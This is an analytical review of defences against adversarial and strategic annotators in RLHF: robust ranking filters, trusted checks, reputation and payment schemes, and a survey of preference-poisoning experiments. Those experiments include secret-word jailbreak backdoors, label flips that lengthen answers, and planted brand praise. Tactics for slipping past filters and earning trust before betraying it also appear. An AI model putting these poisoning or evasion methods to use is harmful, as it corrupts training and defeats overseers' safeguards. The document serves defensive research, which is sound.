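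The analysis starts from Rank Centrality, a standard method that scores items using a random walk between them. The probability of moving from one item to a rival is proportional to the rival's share of the votes between the two. The walk spends more time at items that win often, and each item's score is the share of time spent there. With two items and a 70–30 vote, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3.

If every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model, the errors average out and the estimated scores approach the true ones as votes accumulate. An adversary's votes don't average out. If two items have true scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and 20% of voters always pick the weaker one, the estimates approach 0.56 and 0.44 instead. Datar and colleagues prove that for larger sets too, when a fixed share of voters always backs the weaker item, there are true scores for which the error stays above a fixed level however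 many people vote. The adversary doesn't need to see anybody else's votes to do this.

The remedy is to look at many votes by the same voter together. For each item, the algorithm picks a group of voters at random and has all of them compare the item with the same rivals. A voter scores +1 each time they prefer the item and −1 each time they prefer the rival. If there are ten rivals, all about as good as the item, genuine voters' totals will mostly fall between −6 and 6. An account that always votes against the item will total −10, which a genuine voter would do only about once in 1,000 times.

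An adversary could avoid standing out by backing the item against five rivals and opposing it against the other five, for a total of 0. The algorithm therefore repeats the sum with every possible pattern of reversed signs, 1,024 in all. When the last five votes are reversed, the adversary's accounts each get a total of 10 and stand out again. For each pattern, the algorithm compares every voter's total with the median, which stays close to the genuine voters' totals as long as they are in the majority. It removes the voters who are far from the median, but only if there are more of them in that pattern than chance would explain. It then runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

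The adversary's accounts can survive the filter only if their votes look roughly like genuine votes under every pattern, apart from a few outliers, so they can't move the scores far. Datar and colleagues don't try to identify every Byzantine voter, and they point out that doing so might discard useful votes. They show that the filter removes at most a sixth of the voters in a group by mistake. The number of patterns doubles with each extra rival, so a faster version splits the rivals into smaller sets and checks each set separately.

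### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the voters are Byzantine, but it requires many more votes as their share approaches half. If the adversary has a share (1 − ε)/2 of the voters, the slower version needs at least 18/ε² votes per pair, multiplied by the number of rivals each item has. With ten rivals, that means about 280 votes per pair against an adversary with 10% of the voters and 4,500 against one with 40%.

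The proof is also very loose. Datar and colleagues calculate that the threshold in the fast version can't exclude anyone unless there are more than 10²¹ items to rank. They used much stricter thresholds in their experiments, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

That version did well in simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair. The table shows Kendall's tau between the estimated and true orders, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In one attack, the adversary's accounts always picked the weaker item. In the other, they all voted according to one random ranking.

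| Share of Byzantine voters | Weaker item: no filter | Weaker item: filter | Random ranking: no filter | Random ranking: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

More data reduced the error only when the filter was used. With 20% of voters following a random ranking, increasing both the number of items and the votes per pair from 50 to 250 lowered the error with the filter from 0.13 to 0.09, while the error without it stayed at 0.27.

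The results on real preferences are weaker. Datar and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and replaced up to 20% of the voters. When the replacements submitted the reverse of the true order, the filter cut the error from 0.37 to 0.17. When they all submitted the same random order, the filter didn't help, with an error of 0.27 against 0.24 without it. The comparison somewhat favours the unfiltered method, because Rank Centrality also supplied the "true" scores.

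The proof assumes that all genuine voters share one set of scores and differ only by noise, which isn't true of people who rank sushi or compare chatbot responses. A group of dissenters who vote alike on politics would stand out under some pattern of signs, just as an adversary's accounts would, and the filter would remove both. The proof also needs each voter to compare one item with many others, and a project like Anthropic's would have to pay for that data separately.

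### Why one half is the limit

No algorithm that uses only the votes can do better than one half. Datar and colleagues prove this with two imaginary crowds. In the first, accounts 1 to 50 are genuine and vote according to one set of scores, while accounts 51 to 100 belong to the adversary and vote according to a very different set. In the second, each account votes according to the same scores as before, but accounts 51 to 100 are genuine and accounts 1 to 50 belong to the adversary.

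An algorithm receives the same kind of votes from the same accounts in both crowds, so it has the same chance of giving any particular answer in each. If it were right more than half the time in each crowd, some answers would have to be right in both. But the two sets of scores are too far apart for any answer to be close to both. An adversary with more than half of the accounts can make the surplus accounts always vote the same way. Even an algorithm that ignored those accounts would be left with the 50–50 case.

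To do this, the adversary only has to vote consistently for some other set of scores, as genuine people with different tastes would. It doesn't need its special knowledge, so the limit also applies to an adversary that sees only its own items.

The limit of one half is higher than the 9.1% or 28.6% that can overturn a simple majority because it relies on many votes per account. Suppose each account casts one vote on a single question, and the result is a tie. The crowd might be 100% genuine and evenly split, or an adversary with 28.6% of the accounts might have cancelled out a 70% majority for A among genuine voters. Both cases produce the same data, so the platform cannot distinguish them. It can tolerate an adversarial share close to one half only when accounts answer many questions and genuine voters agree enough to form a pattern.

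Whether an adversary can control half of the accounts is a separate question. John Douceur showed that one entity can pose as many unless somebody vouches for identities.

### What a trusted set adds

The platform can overcome the one-half limit by checking some items itself. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study workers who rate the quality of items, such as answers written by other workers. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, and α may be well below one half. The others can collude, and they know how the reliable workers behave. The project manager wants to find the best items and can personally rate a few items.

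The reliable workers roughly agree about which items are good, so they form one group containing a fraction α of the crowd. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If 20% of workers are reliable, there are at most five. The manager can rate a few random items and choose the group whose judgements best match those ratings.

In practice, any two workers will probably have rated no items in common, so the algorithm can't find the groups by comparing workers directly. Instead, it fills in the missing ratings. Reliable workers would all choose about the same items, so the algorithm looks for a complete table in which many rows are nearly identical. It then averages the rows that best match the manager's ratings and uses the result to select the items.

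Without the manager's ratings, the adversary could copy the reliable workers' behaviour but shuffle the items, so that its accounts praised the wrong ones just as consistently. This is the same symmetry as in Datar and colleagues' two crowds, and the manager's ratings break it. The manager rates after the workers have finished, so the adversary can't fit its answers to those ratings. Workers also receive items at random, so the adversary can't concentrate its accounts on a few items.

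The amount of checking does not depend on the number of workers. To select the best fraction β of the items, with an average quality within ε of the best possible selection, the requirements grow as follows, if there are as many items as workers:

ratings per worker: 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1 / (α β ε)) / (β ε²)

Both formulas leave out constant factors, which this example sets to 1. Suppose the manager wants the better half of the items (β = 0.5) with a tolerance of 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The manager rates about 150 items if half of the workers are reliable, and about 200 if only 20% are. The number of items is the same for a thousand workers as for a million.

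Each worker would have to rate far more items than the manager, about 10,000 in the first case and 156,000 in the second. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number required of workers can probably be reduced, whereas the manager's is already close to the minimum. For now, the theorem shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but it does not provide a practical way to run a labelling platform.

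The theorem also protects average quality rather than quality on any one topic. If a topic makes up 4% of the selected items, the adversary could get every one of them wrong and lower the average quality by at most 0.04, within a tolerance of 0.2. A random sample of 150 items would contain only about six on that topic. A platform that worries about politics therefore needs a separate trusted set for politics, and there the manager's opinions decide which group counts as reliable. The theorem assumes that reliable workers broadly share the manager's ranking, so genuine annotators who don't share it are in the same position as the adversary.

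A trusted *person* can play the same role. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* calculates how often each pair of annotators agrees and uses those rates to sort them into two groups. Agreement alone doesn't reveal which group is genuine. The platform can assume that the larger one is, but this fails once the adversary has more than half of the accounts. Alternatively, it can choose the group that contains an annotator it knows to be honest. In tests on six real datasets with simulated adversaries, the second option kept working when adversaries outnumbered everyone else. Those were classification tasks with right answers, though, so honest annotators had a reason to agree.

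### Is one coordinated adversary the worst case?

A real platform might face several attackers who are unaware of each other. Suppose three attackers hold 20, 30 and 50 accounts. A single adversary who controlled all 100 accounts and knew everything that any of the three knew could submit the same labels as they do. A bound that holds for every possible behaviour of those 100 accounts therefore covers all three attackers.

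A single adversary is at least as dangerous as several with the same resources, because separate attackers can work against each other. Suppose 70% of the genuine labels on a question favour A, and two attackers each write 10% of all the labels. A's share falls to 56% if both attackers choose B, but only to 66% if one chooses A and the other chooses B.

The condition "the same resources" means that the single adversary must have all the attackers' accounts and every power that any of them has. Three attackers with 20% of the accounts each are individually far below one half, but together they have 60%, and no guarantee based on votes alone applies. The platform therefore has to compare the total with the bound, even if it considers each attacker minor. The attackers whom Sanderson and colleagues study poison different stages of training, which no number of labelling accounts can reproduce.

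The argument also works only for bounds that cover every behaviour. Good results against one attack don't count, even if one coordinated adversary carried it out. In Datar and colleagues' simulations with 30% Byzantine voters, always picking the weaker item did far more damage to the unfiltered method than voting by a random ranking, but the random ranking did more damage to the filtered method. Datar and colleagues also mention earlier work that assumed adversarial voters would invert genuine voters' choices. A defence built on that assumption has no guarantee against voters who do something else.

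Detectors are especially likely to depend on one pattern. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* always tries to divide annotators into two groups, so if two attackers behave differently, it could put one of them in with the genuine annotators. The experiments don't test this, because all the simulated adversaries gave the same wrong answers on the items they attacked. Even then, the detector put everybody in one group when the adversaries imitated genuine annotators and attacked only a small share of the items.

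A single adversary can also divide its accounts so that they look like several attackers. The version of Byzantine Spectral Ranking used in the simulations removes outliers only if they make up at least 5% of the voters who compared an item. If 12 out of 100 voters attack the same item, they exceed that threshold. Splitting them into three groups of four, each attacking a different item, keeps them below it unless some genuine voters also look like outliers, but each group then does less damage to its target.

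## What can be proved about misreporting and earned weight

The bounds in the previous section apply to a crowd of genuine voters and an adversary. A strategic annotator is neither, because they have one account and a real opinion but exaggerate it in their labels. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers brief responses and would pick the brief one 60% of the time if they answered honestly, but picks it every time to make the model briefer.

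In a threat model with only two parties, the platform must classify a strategic annotator, a real person who misreports to influence the model, as either genuine or adversarial. If it counts strategic annotators as adversarial, and they make up 10% of annotators alongside 2% controlled accounts, it needs a defence against a coordinated 12%, even though the strategic annotators don't coordinate and many of them want opposite things. It may also filter out real people because they care about the result. If the platform counts them as genuine, it keeps their opinions, but proofs that assume honest Bradley-Terry voters no longer apply to its data. How much that matters depends on how far one person can move the model by misreporting.

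### How far one labeler can move the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2025) studies k labelers who each answer n comparisons chosen by the platform. Each labeler scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights, and can misreport by answering as if those weights were different. The platform wants the model with the highest average score across labelers. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

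Existing methods let a labeler gain by misreporting. Suppose one labeler cares only about accuracy and another only about style. Response A offers 0.5 of each, and response B offers 0.75 of accuracy and no style. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike style as much as they like accuracy, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The platform then picks B, which the first labeler prefers and which is worthless to the second.

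The loss can be much larger. Suppose 100 labelers each give accuracy a weight of 0.01, one other labeler cares only about mentions of a brand, and the platform accepts weights up to 1. One response is accurate, and the other is useless but has a faint brand mention and many emoji, though no labeler cares about emoji. The lone labeler claims to give emoji a weight of 1, which equals the combined weight of the other 100 on accuracy. If the useless response has slightly more emoji than the accurate one has accuracy, it wins, and almost all the possible benefit is lost.

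The lie in this example works only if the other labelers care very little about accuracy. If each gave it a weight of 0.1, the lie would fail. The example also assumes a method that estimates each labeler's weights separately and adds them up. Ordinary RLHF pools the labels, so someone who writes 1% of them can't get the influence of 100 people.

Making a method strategyproof can also worsen its results. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a voting rule with no randomness and three or more possible outcomes is strategyproof only if it always follows one particular voter. Randomness adds little beyond choosing that voter by lottery. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all share a second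 choice worth almost 1 to each of them. The second choice has a total value of nearly 100, but following any one labeler gives a total of about 1. Real preferences are rarely that awkward, so a loss by a factor of k is possible but not expected in practice.

The paper's compromise is to estimate each labeler's weights and take the median for each feature. If five labelers give brevity weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, and the labeler at 3 can claim 100 without changing it. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the labels. With d features and n comparisons, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it.

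The compromise avoids the worst case by assuming the model can change each feature independently, for instance by becoming briefer without leaving out detail. It also needs a lot of data from every labeler. The bound on the model's shortfall includes a term that grows with k√(d/n), so keeping that term constant when the number of labelers doubles takes four times as many comparisons from each. In a crowd as uneven as Anthropic's, most labelers would contribute far too few comparisons.

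A median also doesn't account for how strongly labelers feel. If 60% of labelers give brevity a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4, the average is +1 but the median is −1, however many labelers there are.

### One entity with several labeler identities

A strategyproof method guarantees that a labeler can't gain by misreporting while everyone else's data stay fixed. This still holds for a genuine labeler when an adversary controls some of the other accounts. But it doesn't stop the adversary from gaining influence by reporting its true preference from many accounts. If the adversary wants brand mentions and says so from 20 accounts, the median counts that preference 20 times.

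The median limits what the extra votes achieve. If 2% of accounts all claim an extreme weight, the median moves only from the 50th to the 51st percentile of genuine opinion. That shift can still matter on a closely divided feature, because the median's sign depends on which side has more accounts. If 55% of genuine labelers dislike a feature, an adversary with 9.1% of the accounts can cancel their majority, as in a simple vote.

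### Votes without intensities

Exaggeration works only if labels convey how strongly someone feels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) analyses what happens when labels don't convey this. Pooled RLHF fits one set of weights to everybody's labels. If the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, the model's average effect on people's welfare is the same as if it answered each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked labeler.

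Pooled RLHF is strategyproof in the limit where labelers always choose the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Each label then shows which response the labeler prefers, but not how strongly. Someone who writes 1% of the labels on a question effectively decides it 1% of the time. They can't raise that share by caring more, and voting against their own preference gives it to the other side.

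Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, so they still have some incentive to exaggerate. Someone who prefers the shorter response 60% of the time can choose it every time. But their labels then look like those of someone who always prefers shorter responses, and the platform has to accept that person's labels anyway. It therefore seems reasonable to count strategic annotators as genuine when a platform pools labels and caps the number per account.

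The result holds only if the platform fixes each person's share of the labels in advance, regardless of what they report. An adversary could break this condition by increasing its own share on an uncapped platform, and one with 20 accounts starts with 20 shares. The proof also requires preferences to be linear in a fixed set of features, and the model to choose between responses with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores. The last training step in the usual pipeline instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring response.

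Following random labelers also ignores how strongly people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few people care intensely and a large majority barely cares but leans the other way. That pattern didn't arise in their four datasets of real choices, and the welfare loss was limited. In the dataset of chatbot responses, which had 2,387 annotators, some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

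### Weight earned from past accuracy

Many platforms would rather give more weight to annotators with good records. This breaks the condition that influence can't depend on reports, and it gives annotators another reason to misreport. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

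Hao and Duan's mechanism starts everyone with the same weight. In each round, workers report how likely it is that one response is better than the other, and the platform trains on the weighted average. It later learns the truth and adjusts the weights according to accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that workers who want influence or payment do best by being truthful, and that the total shortfall compared with the most accurate worker grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. So after 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is a tenth as large. Under the median or the usual methods for estimating reliability, the average shortfall need not shrink.

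The crucial assumption is that the platform eventually learns the right answer. This is plausible for Hao and Duan's main example, traffic reports, because California has nearly 40,000 sensors in its roads. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing, such as Mechanical Turk, has no equivalent. There is also no sensor that can determine which of two answers about a politician is better.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) models pairs of users who repeatedly decide whether to interact, with each user seeing only their own payoff. A central algorithm stores a probability of interacting for every pair and adjusts it as payoffs arrive, without needing a right answer. Honest users do almost as well as if they had dealt only with each other from the start, even when most users are dishonest and coordinate.

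The guarantee also holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist, an advantage over filters that treat dissenters as errors. Ignoring constant factors, each dishonest user reduces the honest users' total payoff by at most k^(2/3) times the largest possible payoff, where k is the average number of interactions per user. For k = 1,000, this multiplier is 100. No protocol can reduce the loss below the order of √k, which is about 32 for the same k.

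However, the damage is *per dishonest user*, and the protocol assumes verifiable identities. An adversary that can open 1,000 accounts can do about 1,000 times as much damage as it could with one. A labelling platform would also need to know how much each label helped or harmed someone. It rarely knows this, because the effects appear later in a model trained on everyone's labels.

### Spot checks and the limit on bias

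A third approach uses something like a trusted set. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares evaluators' scores with a trusted check at random moments. Each comparison multiplies an evaluator's weight by exp(−η × discrepancy), where η sets how fast weights change. In simulations where 80% of evaluators were biased, the method recovered the true objective, while the median and the Dawid-Skene algorithm failed.

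An adversary can keep its weight only if its average error is at most twice the check's. Let σ be the check's average error. A truthful evaluator's scores differ from the check by σ on average, while an adversary whose scores are wrong by δ on average must differ from it by at least δ − σ. To keep its weight, the adversary can't differ from the check more than a truthful evaluator does, so δ − σ ≤ σ, which gives δ ≤ 2σ. If the check is typically wrong by half a point on a ten-point scale, the adversary can bias its scores by at most one point on average. An adversary that can't predict the check's errors will usually have to stay well below this limit.

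Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that an adversary within this limit is no longer effectively adversarial. That seems too optimistic, because the bound limits only the *average* bias and the proof assumes that truthful evaluators make no errors. If genuine annotators match the platform's answers 90% of the time, an account can lie on every item about a topic that makes up 10% of the checked items, answer the rest correctly, and match just as often as they do.

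The check must also cover whatever the adversary lies about. In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid containing lava and worthless "candy". The biased evaluators praised the candy and played down the lava. The platform checked only the lava, which was enough to catch them. If they had lied only about the candy, they would have kept their weight.

### Accounts that turn once they are trusted

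Earned weight gives an adversary a reason to label accurately at first. Suppose a platform uses the same weight rule with η = 0.5. Over 100 checked labels, every genuine annotator makes 15 errors, while the adversary takes more care and makes 5 on each controlled account. Each error multiplies an account's weight by 0.61, so a controlled account then has 148 times the weight of a genuine one. An adversary with 20 of the 1,000 accounts now has 75% of the total weight.

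If the accounts then start lying on everything, each loses its advantage over genuine annotators after about 12 checks. If the platform checks one label in ten, the adversary needs about 1,000 labels per account to build this trust and can then submit about 120 false labels per account before losing the advantage. If the adversary lies only on subjects that the platform can't check, it never loses the advantage.

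Capping each account's weight greatly limits the adversary's influence. If no account can have more than three times the weight of a typical genuine one, the adversary's 2% of accounts gives it at most 5.8% of the weight. The platform can also let a good record protect an account from penalties without increasing its weight.

The published guarantees deal with this strategy to different degrees:

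- Hao and Duan's platform deploys the updated model before it verifies the answers, so the first round of lies gets through. Their proof of truthfulness also assumes that workers want influence or payment for its own sake, whereas this adversary earns influence in order to spend it.
- Christiano's bound covers any sequence of behaviour, including a late betrayal. But it limits the honest users' net loss. An account that has brought them benefits worth 500 could later do harm worth 500, plus the permitted 100, without violating the bound.
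- Ghasemi and Crowley simulated adversaries that lie first and become more honest as they lose trust, which is the opposite order.

### Paying for honest reports

A platform can also pay for honesty without knowing the right answers, by comparing people's reports. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example in which Alice reviews a plumber. She thinks the next customer has an 87% chance of good service if he did good work for her, and a 39% chance if he did bad work. The platform pays $1.54 for a positive review that matches another customer's, $2.62 for a negative one that matches, and nothing otherwise. After bad service, an honest review earns her $1.60 on average and a false one $0.60. After good service, an honest review also earns her $1 more on average than a false one.

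One person with several accounts could make their reviews match, but Jurca and Faltings prove that suitable payments can make honest reporting the best strategy for someone who controls all but one of the reports, provided the remaining one is honest. The payments score the controlled reports as a joint forecast of the remaining report, and the total is highest when the forecast reflects what the person observed. This guarantee holds beyond the one-half limit because it assumes the adversary wants money rather than a particular result. In 5,000 simulated problems, however, the cost of the payments grew exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the reports.

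The method also assumes that people are reporting on the same thing and start with the same beliefs. Suppose Alice disliked the plumber's work but knows that 80% of customers like it. A positive review would earn her $1.23 on average and an honest one only $0.52. On a divisive subject, dissenters paid this way would learn to vote with the majority.

An adversary may also gain from something outside the platform. Jurca and Faltings allow for this by letting the designer choose how much more honesty must pay than lying, but the payments rise in proportion to that margin. Alice's scheme costs about $1.40 per review for a margin of $1. Suppose an adversary expects $1 million from a model that favours its product, and needs 1,000 false labels to get it. Each false label is worth $1,000, so the platform would have to pay about $1,400 for an honest one. Since it doesn't know which accounts the adversary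 controls, it would have to pay that rate for all 50,000 labels, or $70 million, and the scheme still wouldn't resist collusion. Payments of any size may fail to deter an adversary with a political aim.

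## Poisoning experiments that give the attacker the data or the model

If filters and payments don't stop every false label, a platform needs to know how the remaining ones would affect a language model. Researchers have tested this since 2023. Collecting new preference labels is expensive, so they usually download an existing dataset, change part of it and train a model on the result. The attacker in these experiments can therefore choose which labels to change from the whole dataset, which an adversary with many accounts can't do. Some of these attackers can also read a model's internal scores or write the responses that annotators compare.

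### The attacks from 2023 to 2026

One of the earliest experiments is also the closest to this threat model. In November 2023, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* described an annotator who puts a secret word in harmful prompts and labels the more harmful response as the better one. The annotator wants a model that behaves normally until someone uses the secret word, and then answers any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr simulated this annotator by editing some of the harmlessness data collected by Bai and colleagues. They usually picked the conversations at random, so their attacker didn't need to know anything about other people's labels.

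Two papers with several authors in common then looked at attackers who can change labels but not prompts or responses. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RankPoison, an attack that selects existing labels to flip so that the model gives longer answers, which take more computation to produce, without becoming less safe. The attack can also be set up to lengthen answers only when a question contains a trigger word. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to make a reward model score one chosen response above or below the others, using chatbot safety data, simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon reviews.

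The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, April 2024) has more power. This attacker adds whole comparisons to the dataset, including responses written by another language model to praise or criticise a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees. Some of these responses also enter the supervised fine-tuning data, the example answers that the model being trained learns to imitate before any reward model scores its output.

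In June of that year, Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning only 0.5% of the data put backdoors in models trained with DPO. Their attacker chose which examples to poison using scores from a model trained on the clean data. In October, Fu and colleagues published *PoisonBench*, which compares how easily different models can be poisoned through preference data. They found that larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and that the damage grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share.

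The last column of the table lists what each attacker can do that an adversary who only has accounts cannot. The last two rows cover mainly theoretical papers, which are discussed below.

| Experiment | Attacker writes | Attacker reads | Share changed | Model and result | Beyond the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, November 2023 | Prompts and labels | Responses to its own prompts | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the final model | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters: a secret word unlocks harmful answers | Nothing, if accounts write prompts |
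| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | The dataset | 5%, in a re-run by Kusaka and colleagues | Llama 2 and Phi-3.5: answers 25% to 163% longer | Chooses among everyone's labels |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | The dataset and, in some versions, a reward model's features or scores | 0.3% for the reward model, 1% to 5% for the final model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters: the reward model ranks the chosen response first, and the final model picks it 93% to 99% of the time | Chooses among everyone's labels and may read the model |
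| Baumgärtner and colleagues, April 2024 | Whole comparisons | The dataset | 1% to 4.6% of comparisons, 2.3% to 5.1% of fine-tuning examples | FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters: 18 of 24 attacks succeed | Writes responses and fine-tuning examples |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, June 2024 | Prompts and labels | The dataset and a trained model's scores | 0.5% | Models trained with DPO: a backdoor | Reads scores and chooses among everyone's items |
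| Kusaka and colleagues, November 2025 | Labels | The dataset and the reward model's features | 3.5% to 4.6% | The same models as in the re-run: answers 27% to 127% longer | Chooses among everyone's labels and reads features |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, May 2026 | Labels | The dataset and its gradients | 7 of 50 labels, or 10 of 401 | A small DPO model: moves to a target known to be reachable | Chooses among everyone's labels and reads gradients |

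### What an attacker gains from seeing the data

Seeing the rest of the data makes little difference to someone planting a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr also tested an attacker who poisoned only the conversations where a clean reward model scored the two responses furthest apart. They measured how often the resulting reward model preferred the safer response when a prompt contained the secret word, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Without poisoning, the figure was 73%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it was 49% for the informed attacker and 43% for one who picked conversations at random. At 3%, the informed attacker did better (29% against 38%), but above that the two were about equal. The secret word appears in no genuine prompt, so almost any harmful conversation can train the reward model to prefer harmful responses when the word is present.

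The reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% even when the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the data, so a platform that tested it only on ordinary prompts would not notice the poisoning.

An attacker who flips labels without a secret word has to outweigh genuine labels on similar responses, so its choice of which labels to flip matters much more. In Wu and colleagues' best-known result, the attacker flips 0.3% of the labels, about 90 of 30,000 comparisons. So few are enough because many responses in the dataset are nearly identical, and the attacker can flip the comparisons that involve near-copies of its target. An adversary with 2% of the accounts and randomly assigned items would receive only about two of those 90 comparisons.

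The 0.3% result is also the most extreme in the paper and comes from a single training run. With 10% of labels flipped, the best attack succeeded about 90% of the time on one simulated robot but only slightly more than half the time on two others. On Amazon reviews, the attacker needed to flip 5% of labels for complete success against a neural network and 10% against a simpler linear model. The 0.3% result therefore reflects repetition in one safety dataset as much as it reflects reward models in general.

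Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who could see and change only part of the dataset, which is closer to what an adversary with many accounts could do. The attacks' success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. However, they ran this test only on robots and games, so it doesn't show whether the attack on chatbot data would still work with partial access.

Three existing defences had no significant effect against the attack on chatbot data when the attacker flipped 0.3% of labels. One searches for unusual data points, another removes the labels that the model fits worst and retrains (much like the trimming that Mandal and colleagues analyse), and the third adds randomness to the labels. Adding randomness worked better on Amazon reviews, where it cut the success rate of an attack with 10% of labels from 100% to about 60% for promoting a target and about 40% for demoting one.

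A dataset can have few enough annotators to make these shares realistic. Wu and colleagues point out that just 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the collection they took their safety data from. That is about 4,700 pairs each, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of the total. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, giving each a small part of the data, and taking a majority vote among several labels on the same item.

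### Why a poisoned reward model may not poison the final model

Rando and Tramèr needed ten times as much poisoned data to corrupt the final model as to corrupt the reward model, because the attacker has much less control over the last stage of training. The attacker's labels train the reward model directly. In the last stage, the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can neither choose nor label the responses.

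The backdoor then takes hold only if the training prompts include the secret word, the language model sometimes gives a harmful response to those prompts, and the reward model scores those responses clearly higher than harmless ones. More poisoned data helps with the first and third conditions by putting the word in more prompts and widening the gap between the scores. If the reward model gets most of these comparisons wrong, but only by a little, the training signal may be too weak to change the language model.

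The experiment also assumes that the platform reuses the annotators' prompts in this last stage, as Bai and colleagues did. If the platform used other people's prompts instead, the secret word would never appear during that stage, which would presumably make the backdoor much harder to plant, although Rando and Tramèr didn't test this.

*Best-of-Venom* shows the same problem with numbers. Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the language model on these winners. They did this three times. A reward model that favours praise for Coca-Cola has no effect if none of the 32 responses contains any. If a model praises Coca-Cola in a share q of its responses, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of the 32 does so is

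1 − (1 − q)³²

This is 3% when q is 0.1% and 82% when q is 5.3%. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target, in the intended tone, in more than 5.3% of its responses. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the poisoned reward model preferred the planted response to the original favourite at least 82.8% of the time.

Once both conditions hold, training can amplify the poison instead of diluting it. The winning responses from one round become the training data for the next, so mentions of the target become more common each time. In 10 of the 24 attacks, at least 95% of the test prompts got a response that praised the target by the end. All 10 were aimed at praise. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if responses with the intended sentiment became steadily more common and reached at least 10%. Attacks aimed at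 criticism were harder, and in five of them, 3% or less of the test prompts ended up with a response that criticized the target.

Baumgärtner and colleagues accept that the attack can be too aggressive, since a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in almost every answer would soon be noticed. They also found that when a clean reward model chose among the poisoned language model's responses, it rarely picked the ones that mentioned the target until these were already in the majority. They therefore suggest taking the fine-tuning examples and the preference labels from different sources as a possible defence.

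The attack by Wu and colleagues lost little of its effect in the last stage. With 1% of labels flipped, the final model picked the target response 93% of the time, compared with under 1% without the attack. But that attack targeted only one response, while Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had to work for any harmful request. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about murder, 3% of the data was enough to corrupt the final model, though the effect mostly stayed within that topic. An adversary that can choose its own subject therefore needs less data if it chooses a narrow one.

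DPO skips the reward model, which may be why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of the data. But their attacker also used a trained model to choose its examples, so we can't attribute the gap between 0.5% and 5% to DPO alone.

### The fewest flips that work

Two later papers calculate how few labels an attacker would have to flip. Most of their theory assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which makes the effect of a flip easy to work out. For comparison i, let Δᵢ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let θᵢ be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. The Bradley-Terry loss then depends on the labels only through the sum

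Σ θᵢ Δᵢ

Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model. If length is the only feature, flipping the label on one pair of responses that differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping the labels on two pairs that each differ by 50.

Kusaka and colleagues use this to reduce the number of labels that existing attacks need to flip. Their method sums the labels that an attack would produce, then looks for a smaller set of flips that gives the same sum. With more labels per feature, there are more alternative sets to choose from. In artificial data, the method began to reduce the number of flips once there were about five comparisons per feature.

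The reductions in flipped labels on real data were modest. Kusaka and colleagues started from a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of labels. They could drop 8% to 13% of those flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000, but none on one with fewer than 4,000. Attacks with fewer flips were sometimes weaker. For the model Phi-3.5, using 30% fewer flips on the largest dataset cut the increase in answer length from 55% to 27%. Simply running RankPoison with fewer flips might have worked as well, but the main results don't include that comparison.

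This attacker needs to know the whole labelled dataset and the reward model's features. It may be able to guess the features, because the experiments took them from the model that training started from, and many companies start from a model that anyone can download. It would have no similar way to see other people's labels.

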